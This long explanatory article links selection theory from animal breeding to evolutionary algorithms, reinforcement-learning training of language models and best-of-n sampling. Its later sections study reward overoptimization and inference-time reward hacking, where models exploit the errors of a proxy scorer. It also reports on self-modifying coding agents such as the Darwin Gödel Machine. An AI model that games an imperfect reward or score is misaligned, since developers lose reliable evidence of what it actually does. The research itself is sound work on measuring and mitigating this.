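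Pook and colleagues did almost as well with a simpler method, which lowered an animal's score if it was closely related to the top-ranked animals and then applied an ordinary cut-off. Total gain rose by 4.3% and inbreeding fell by 16%, with virtually no early loss of gain. Penalising relationship to the whole population, as the US dairy index Net Merit does, was less effective.

They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best combination of methods. When they gave early gains more weight, the best scheme it found used only 32 mothers instead of 100, selected males by optimum contribution, and restricted mating between relatives. This scheme gained 31% more than truncation selection in the first generation and 5.1% more over 50 generations, with 10% less inbreeding. A breeder can select harder and still gain more in the long run if the chosen parents are sufficiently unrelated.

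The simulation may underestimate the benefit of limiting inbreeding, because it leaves out the harm that inbreeding does to health and fertility. But variation tends to disappear faster in such simulations than in real herds, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gains.

### Faster gains from DNA

Breeders can now also increase the response through genomic selection, which estimates an animal's breeding value from thousands of DNA markers. The estimates come from comparing the markers and records of many other animals. Breeders can therefore choose a bull soon after birth instead of waiting years for his daughters' milk records.

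Genomic selection has sped up progress in dairy cattle. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* (2025) reports that the rate of improvement rose by 50% to 100% for most traits, and by more for some with low heritability. *Genetic Differentiation and Selection Signatures Revealed by Two Successive Genomic Selection* (2025) cites Guinan and colleagues, who analyzed 154,008 US bulls and 33 million cows and found that genetic gain had increased by up to 192% since breeders adopted genomic selection in 2009. Inbreeding in Holsteins, measured from DNA, rose over the same period.

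In principle, genomic selection could lose less variation per generation than selection on pedigrees. A pedigree gives newborn full brothers the same estimated breeding value, so breeders tend to keep or reject them together. DNA markers show which brother inherited the better genes. But genomic selection also shortens generations, which means more rounds of selection per year, and breeders may use the most promising young males very heavily.

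*Genomic Analysis, Progress and Future Perspectives in Dairy Cattle Selection* (2021) reports a significant rise in the rate of inbreeding in Holsteins but not in two French breeds, the Montbéliarde and the Normande. Genomic selection therefore does not inevitably speed up inbreeding, and how breeders use it probably matters too.

*Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs* (2025) gives a more controlled comparison by simulating a breeding programme. Genomic selection of females increased both genetic gain and inbreeding. The rate of inbreeding was 78% to 82% higher than with selection on the hens' own records, but only 14% higher than with selection on pedigree-based estimates. The second difference may be smaller because pedigree-based estimates also favour whole families, although that comparison also used shorter generations.

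The genomic schemes produced less gain per unit of inbreeding in the first two comparisons. Pook and colleagues caution against judging a programme by that ratio alone, because it favours programmes that improve slowly. They suggest adjusting the number of parents until the programmes have similar rates of inbreeding, and then comparing their gains.

Inbreeding rates may also not reflect all of the long-term harm. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022) simulated 50 generations and found that genomic selection always gave the greatest short-term response. According to the second paper in the series (2023), rare useful versions of genes may be at greater risk under this method because it is thought to concentrate on genes that contribute a lot to the current variation, and a rare version contributes little. Rare useful versions can also add the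 most to the eventual limit if they survive.

Many breeding programmes aim to keep inbreeding below a fixed rate. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* (2022) cites a recommended maximum of 0.5% to 1% per generation, which corresponds to an N of 50 to 100. Optimum-contribution selection can enforce such a limit, but *Impact of kinship matrices on genetic gain and inbreeding* (2023) notes that dairy breeders have not widely adopted it. One obstacle is that the computer may allocate matings that a farm cannot carry out. Many breeders also prefer to use only the males with the highest estimated breeding values.

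## Repeated selection in evolutionary algorithms and language-model training

Programmers also rank a population, keep the top fraction and repeat. Barton and Paixao worked out their budget rule partly for these programmers. A genetic algorithm usually stores each candidate solution as a string of numbers. It scores every string, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining parts of the survivors (crossover) and changing a few values at random (mutation).

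In 1993 Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen modelled their "breeder genetic algorithm" on the work of animal breeders. They used the breeder's equation and heritability to predict how the algorithm would behave, according to Poonawala's *The Science of Breeding and its application to the Breeder Genetic Algorithm(BGA)*. Physicists later adapted the algorithm to particle theories. *Genetic Algorithms and Experimental Discrimination of SUSY Models* describes a population of 300 candidates, each a list of eight numbers, and reports that a version of the breeder algorithm worked best.

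### How an algorithm uses up its variation

Suppose each string has 100 positions that hold either 0 or 1, and its score is the number of 1s. The environment doesn't affect the score, so heritability is 1 and the response is i × σ. If a share p of the positions hold 1s and the positions vary independently, the variance of the score is 100 × p(1 − p). A random starting population has p = ½ and σ = 5, so keeping the top 20% raises the mean score by about 7 in the first generation. As p approaches 1, the variance approaches zero and so does the response.

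For strings of length ℓ, p rises by i × √(p(1 − p)/ℓ) per generation. Starting from p = ½, it reaches 1 after

t = π√ℓ / (2i) generations.

*Let's Get Ready to Rumble* gives this formula and traces the approach to Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen. With 100 positions, the population converges in about 11 generations if the programmer keeps the top 20%, and about 20 generations with the top half. In both cases, the first half of the run brings 71% of the gain. The formula ignores chance losses, so it holds only for fairly large populations.

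This plateau does no harm, because every string is now perfect. In harder problems, a population can converge on a poor solution. Suppose a program is designing a bridge. A suspension bridge would be better than an arch, but the best early designs are all arches. After a few rounds of strict selection, only arches remain, and combining two of them produces another arch.

Under strong selection, an evolutionary algorithm can lose its variation before it finds the best solution, which programmers call premature convergence. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014) explains that the fitter individuals take over the population early. Once they have all gathered around the wrong peak, no variation remains for selection to act on, and the search is no more efficient than random guessing until a lucky mutation occurs. The usual remedies slow the loss of variation. One is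 to lower the scores of candidates that resemble many others, much as cattle breeders penalise close relatedness. *Evolutionary Dataset Optimisation* (2019) keeps truncation selection but adds a few "lucky" parents, chosen at random from below the cut-off.

### Training a model on its own best answers

A language model can take the place of the breeding population. It chooses each word partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question. If a programmer keeps the best answers and trains the model on them, similar answers become more likely in the next round.

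*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project published in August 2026, tested whether the breeder's equation and the related Price equation can predict what happens in such a loop. The author first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B (4 and 7 billion parameters), to favour risky gambles or to describe their own code as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model then trained on those. The author used separate prompts to score the result from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score was the share of answers that chose the risky option.

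The judge didn't necessarily select for risk, so risk-taking could change as a correlated response. The prediction uses two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' risk scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Then

average of kept answers − average of all six ≈ spread × agreement.

Suppose the six answers average 0.50, with a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.6. The kept answers should average 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.68. If the spread falls to 0.05, the same judge can raise the average by only 0.03. The formula omits selection intensity, but this makes little difference because the best two of six normally distributed answers lie about one standard deviation above the mean. Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual difference between the average of the kept answers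 and the average of all answers.

The model then moved roughly to the average of the answers it had trained on, as if heritability were 1. This rule predicted the next measurement with an average error of 0.081, a useful but modest improvement over the 0.128 error from assuming no change. The improvement was larger over whole runs, where forecasts using only first-round measurements missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

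Most of the movement came in the first round. On average, the measured value was 0.31 from its starting point after one round and 0.43 after four. Some levelling off is unavoidable on a scale that ends at 1, because the spread must shrink when nearly every answer makes the same choice. With random noise added to the forecasts, 89% of the final values fell within bands meant to contain 80%, so the bands were slightly too wide.

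In one run, the value had stopped changing because the answers had become nearly identical. The author added answers from the original model, which restored the variation, and the value began to change again. In another run, the value had risen almost to its maximum, then fell after the author replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer. These interventions resemble crossing a stalled line and reversing selection in breeding, but each result comes from a single run.

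The main source of error was that agreement changed during training. A judge that favours risk among cautious answers may not do so among reckless ones. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this was enough to send some up and others down. The genetic correlations in Falconer's mice shifted in the same way. The project covered only two small models, two traits and short loops, so it provides little evidence about what would happen after fifty rounds.

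### Rewarding answers that a program can check

AI developers more often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks each one and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the strength of the push on each answer is

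(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65, so rare successes count for more. The algorithm also uses the wrong answers, unlike a farmer, who learns nothing more from a bird she has rejected. As in breeding, selection needs differences to act on. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

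To find out what this training adds, researchers compare a trained model with the "base" model it started from. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained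 versions could. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, and had put some others out of reach.

A model might sometimes reach a correct final number by bad reasoning, and more tries give it more chances. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that training on a stronger model's answers did raise the share of problems solved at every number of tries. This is similar to a breeder bringing in variation from another line.

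### Does longer training add abilities?

Researchers at NVIDIA reached a more optimistic conclusion the same year with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports their objection that most studies stop after a few hundred training steps, before a model has time to find new ways of reasoning. ProRL ran for thousands of steps, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites it as evidence against an early plateau.

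However, ProRL eventually leveled off. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the ProRL model from step 3,000, with either the usual 16 answers per problem or 512.

| Answers per problem | Extra training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic and other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 56 hours | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
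| 512 | 98 hours | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 174 hours | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Progress nearly stopped with 16 answers, but with 512 all three scores kept rising, though only by about one to two points in total. Robertson's argument about population size may explain the difference. A correct approach that the model takes 1% of the time is missing from 85% of batches of 16 but from fewer than 1% of batches of 512. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that training can accidentally make approaches that weren't sampled less likely, and that this risk shrinks as the batch grows. So the plateau at 3,000 steps was not a selection limit. However, the team compared only two batch sizes, and Yue and colleagues had found that going from 8 to 32 answers helped only slightly.

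*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, autumn 2026) helps to separate better reasoning from other improvements. Short training mostly taught a small model to present its answers in the format the checking program expected. Another 2,000 steps of training beyond an apparent plateau raised the share of correct answers, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's reasoning. But the researchers also examined 29 problems that a related model seemed to solve only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 tries.

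Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model wrote the answer, but whenever the two models' first choices for the next word or symbol differed, they used the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

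With 256 tries, the base model and the trained model solved nearly the same share of the problems (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination solved 67.5%. The trained model had apparently learned useful decisions but lost some of the base model's variety, and mixing the two restored it. The combination's lead is statistically clear over the trained model but not over the base model. The researchers caution that 256 tries cannot show everything a model can do.

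### Old parts in new combinations

The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because selection can produce something new entirely from old parts. No bird in the farmer's founding flock has all the best gene versions, but mating and selection can eventually bring them together in one bird. Training may combine simple skills in a similar way. Suppose a problem has five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.03% of tries, so 256 tries will usually all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 59% of the time. The ability looks new when measured by pass@256, although the base model already had every skill it needed.

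*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this account with theory and experiments. In *h1* (2025), training on problems that gradually increased to three steps raised accuracy on four-step problems from 6.7% to 15.6%. After training on single steps alone, the model solved 39% of two-step problems, less than the 69% expected from multiplying single-step accuracies as if errors were independent. It also had to learn to keep track of a longer chain.

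A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so some researchers supply the first correct solutions from another source. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the trained model could solve. They trained the model on those solutions, then used ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone left it 0.5 points below. The result shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but some of the gain came from the stronger model's help.

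As of late 2026, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues on short training with fixed problems and few answers per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) goes further, treating the loss of solutions the base model could already find as the first problem to fix. Clear gains in pass@256 have come mostly when researchers added harder problems in stages or used help from another model. Nearly all these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems that leading companies train.

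### When one strategy takes over

Accuracy sometimes collapses instead of levelling off. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report runs in which accuracy rose for a long time and then suddenly crashed. This happened in two families of models and with five versions of reinforcement learning, including two that penalise a model for straying from its starting point.

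Huang and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies, which they define as groups of answers that training makes more or less likely together. These groups correspond roughly to solution methods, such as solving a problem by algebra or by geometry. They prove that, under common training conditions, nearly all the probability for a given problem will probably end up on one strategy. This resembles fixation in a flock, except that fixation there normally stops the gains without reversing them. They also argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to solve a varied set of problems, so accuracy falls once training reduces the number below that minimum.

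The researchers also derived a warning signal that compares the changes different answers would make to the model's output. It equals 1 if the changes are unrelated and rises towards the number of answers if they are all the same. In the experiments it passed a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell, whereas the score alone gave no reason to stop.

To prevent the collapse, Huang and colleagues had another model suggest four methods for each training problem. They trained on answers using each method and added a penalty if one method's probability rose faster than the others'. This is similar to keeping the best mouse from every family. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. The difference is only four problems out of 30, but this training also came first on all the other tests in the main comparison.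 The benefit came from keeping the four methods in balance, since suggesting them without the penalty brought little or no improvement.

Huang and colleagues expect some runs to escape the crash, and it did not occur on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The theory does not apply there because each question has only four possible answers, so a model can score reasonably well with very few strategies.

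### Searches that keep an archive

In the experiments described so far, selection changes the model, but other systems leave the model unchanged and use it to generate variation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of computer programs in a database. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model reads some of the better programs and writes modified versions, which an evaluator scores. Only top-ranked programs that work correctly go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

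Such a strict cut-off could easily cause premature convergence, so AlphaEvolve also protects variety. It can divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, and it can use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one. A program can therefore survive even if a very different one scores higher.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on its archive even more. Each individual is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the software that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent rewrites its own software to produce a new agent. Every new agent that still runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. Agents are more likely to become parents if they score well and have had few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This is deliberately not truncation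 selection, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that becomes useful only later.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model inside the agents never changed, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent. The same tests guided the search and measured its success, but the improvements carried over to other models and tasks.

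According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents using each agent's own score, while its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates whole lineages. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

Other recent systems change how the search finds and tests new programs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) adds solutions from outside the population. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the archive and islands but lets an agent run experiments on a program before submitting it for a score. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

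An archive isn't always necessary. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) keeps only the best program and prompts a language model to improve it, which is the strictest possible form of truncation selection. The search broke ten records for packing circles and cost $28. Perhaps most improvements to a circle-packing program take few enough steps that a search rarely has to return to an earlier program.

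An archive does not guarantee progress either. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes runs with a small model in which two archive-based systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, stopped improving and did worse than just asking the model for a program. These systems show the model earlier programs as examples. Misleading examples make the model less likely to write the best solution, and the programs it writes instead become further misleading examples. The paper proposes training the model during the search to remedy this.

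### Where the comparison with breeding breaks down

Language-model training most resembles animal breeding when the problems and the judge stay fixed and the model learns only from its own answers. Selection then uses up the variation among those answers, as it does in a small closed flock. Programmers, however, can change some conditions that a farmer can't.

Programmers can produce variation on demand, whereas a farmer breeding heavier birds has to wait for mutations, most of which may make the birds lighter. A programmer can sample 512 answers instead of 16, or bring back answers from the base model. A capable language model also doesn't change programs at random, so a larger share of its changes may be improvements. The quality of the variation still depends on the model, as the stalled OpenEvolve runs show.

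A hen at her laying peak has little room to improve, but when a model solves nearly every problem it gets, programmers can replace the problems with harder ones. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 problem generators that raise the difficulty whenever the model gets 90% right. Continuing to train the ProRL model on these problems raised its average score on six tests by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, with over three times as much computing.

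Finally, programmers can keep every past winner. They can copy a program from the first round of a search exactly, with almost no effort, and use it as a parent a thousand rounds later. Breeders can freeze semen and store seed, but mating breaks up a winner's combination of genes, and stored material can be lost, as the original Illinois maize seed was.

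## Selecting machine outputs by an imperfect score

A programmer can also select among a model's answers without training the model on the winners. In best-of-n, the programmer draws n answers to the same question, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring answer. This is a single round of truncation selection with a selected fraction of 1/n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

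The score usually comes from a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train the reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The score is the proxy, and the target is what the developer wants, such as a correct or helpful answer.

### What one round gains

Suppose that proxy and target are jointly normal across a model's answers, with correlation r, and that we measure both in standard deviations. The line that predicts the target from the proxy then has slope r at every score, so an answer that scores 2 above average has an expected target of 2r above average. Averaging over the winners gives

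expected gain in the target = r × expected maximum of n draws.

The selection intensity for keeping the best of n outputs is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and r corresponds to accuracy in the breeder's equation. The selected answer is used directly, so none of its advantage is lost in inheritance.

| n | Average proxy score of the kept answer | Target gain, r = 0.5 | Target gain, r = 0.9 |
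|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.47 |

The expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before. A better scorer can improve the result more than many extra draws. With r = 0.5, a programmer needs more than 200 draws to match 10 draws with r = 0.9.

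The winning answer's score overstates its quality, because some answers win through scoring errors in their favour. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If proxy and target are jointly normal with correlation r = 0.5, the target gains half as much as the proxy, in standard deviations, and never falls as n grows. If the target does fall, the two cannot be jointly normal with a positive correlation.

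### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four forms in 2018. Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied these forms to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Two of the four forms matter most here.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and selection favours lucky noise as well as real quality. If both are normal, the share of the proxy's advantage that carries over to the target is

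variance of target / (variance of target + variance of noise).

This ratio has the same form as heritability. A correlation of 0.5 means the noise has three times the variance of the target. Regressional error makes the gains smaller but cannot reverse them.

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a link that holds among ordinary answers breaks down among extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length. Selection then favors answers far longer than any in that data, where the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw models give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

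In both forms, the score keeps rising while the target stalls or falls, much as milk yield rose while dairy cows became less fertile. A programmer who watches only the score will not notice the problem. In a breeding plateau, by contrast, the measured trait stops changing. Best-of-n also does not use up variation, because it leaves the model unchanged and the model generates a new set of answers for each question.

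### Three ways for the target to fall

One possible cause is scoring error with a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value rises, so huge errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose a scorer is perfect except for a fault that gives one answer in 1,000 an enormous bonus, whatever its quality. The bonuses vary so much in size that the answer with the largest bonus always scores highest. The kept answer is then excellent if no answer in the batch has a bonus, but only average if any does.

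| n | Chance that a bonus decides the winner | Expected target gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for a selector that keeps every output scoring above a cut-off t. They assumed that the error is independent of the target. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target value of the kept outputs returns to the average of all outputs as t rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and the target has no upper limit, the average target value of the kept outputs rises without limit.

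Independent error can therefore cancel the whole gain, but it cannot make the kept answers worse than unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

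An extremal breakdown can do more damage. In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy matched the target except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower target. Even if such a fault affects only the top 5% of answers, the winner of 10 draws comes from that group about 40% of the time, and the winner of 50 draws 92% of the time. From about n = 50, a less greedy selection rule achieved a target about 10% higher than best-of-n.

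Even normal scores can produce a fall if right and wrong answers differ in spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The best of many normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. If right answers have the higher mean, μ_c, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up at about

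n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

Suppose right answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average. The top score among wrong answers matches the top score among right ones after about 270,000 draws if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 260 draws if it is 1.3, and about 23 if it is 1.4. With more draws than that, accuracy falls towards zero. The formula is approximate and ignores how common right answers are, but it shows that a small difference in spread can greatly change the number of draws it takes for wrong answers to match right ones.

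Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. A reward model can therefore compare two typical answers well but still choose badly among thousands.

### Gold and proxy scorers in 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this kind of failure. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the "gold" score, as the target. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n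 or reinforcement learning.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection has changed an answer's probability, taken over the answers the new process gives. Best-of-n has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 draws score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The average of log u among winners is −1/n, and therefore

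distance = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If there are no ties, this comes to 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000 for any model or scorer.

In both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the distance, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d),

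where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and on the method. If proxy and target were jointly normal, the gain from best-of-n would grow roughly in proportion to d and β would be about zero. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal error, while regressional error lowers α.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the distance. If the peak came at n = 150, losing the whole gain would take about 25 million draws. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

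Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak before declining. The change with size was smooth enough to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not much change when the decline began.

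Reinforcement learning covered far more distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so distance cannot be used to compare the two methods. They behaved more similarly at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

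A gold model only stands in for people, who can be misled or wrong about what they want. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The 2022 curves do not measure this second gap, between human judgement and the target.

### What later work has added

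Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew in line with √(log M). That curve explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, against 80% for one based on √M. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

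If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer with 100 comparisons would need 100 million to double it. Aouad and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, under which the distance should grow with log M. Stopping earlier wastes information in the comparisons, and going further risks optimising the scorer's errors. Under this rule, n in best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

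Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a scorer with a small average error can still fail. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall from a good comparison model is at most about

C/n + ε√n,

where C is larger if the base model rarely gives good answers, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because the scorer's error may be concentrated in a few rare answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with ε = 0.01 looks excellent. But it could have the same ε if it were right about everything except one answer in 10,000, a worthless one that it rates as perfect. With 10,000 draws, that answer turns up 63% of the time.

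Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with a more cautious method that accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative to taking a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Both methods could draw up to 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious selection |
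|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection. Independent error cannot cause this, however heavy its tail, so OASST's highest scores must have gone disproportionately to wrong answers. With the two largest reward models, the cautious method brought no benefit. But a larger reward model does not always prevent declines. Yano and colleagues saw them often with a model of 8 billion parameters, even though it ranked near the top of a standard test for reward models.

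Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the target has at most one turning point as n grows. As stated, the theorem is too general, because the relationship between score and target can reverse more than once. Suppose answers are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance that the highest-scoring of n answers is good rises to 60% at n = 3, drops to 1% at n = 50 and approaches 100% by n = 100,000. One turning point is still a reasonable expectation when the scorer goes wrong only among the highest scores.

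### Drawing fewer answers

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing selection near the point where the true score peaks, but the programmer has to know where that is. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. They tested it on small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. HedgeTune found a stopping point near the peak when the true score rose and then fell. If the proxy conflicted with the true score from the start, the best choice was not to select at all.

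True scores may be hard to obtain or unavailable, so Yano and colleagues estimate the peak from the proxy scores alone. After at least 32 draws, their program fits two normal curves to the scores. They assume that the curve with the higher mean represents right answers. The program stops drawing if the other curve is wider and n has passed the estimated n*. On problems where accuracy would have fallen with more draws, this method improved accuracy and used less computing. It did not improve accuracy where more draws would have kept helping, and it can fail if wrong answers have the higher average score.

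Theory also supports a smaller n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) evaluate methods by win rate, how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the base model. They prove that, under mild conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good by this measure as any method can be. Performance still declines when n is too large, and they propose a variant that avoids this decline as n grows.

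### Staying close to familiar answers

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for KL distance from the base model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it, although they warned that other training settings might give a different result.

Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if errors have heavy tails. Suppose one answer in a million from the base model gets a score of a million or more through error. A model that gave such answers one time in 10,000 would raise its average score by about 100, yet its distance from the base model would be less than 0.0005, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. The average score can therefore rise greatly with almost no penalty and no improvement in the target. Training might not produce such a model, and developers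 can rule out this failure by capping the score.

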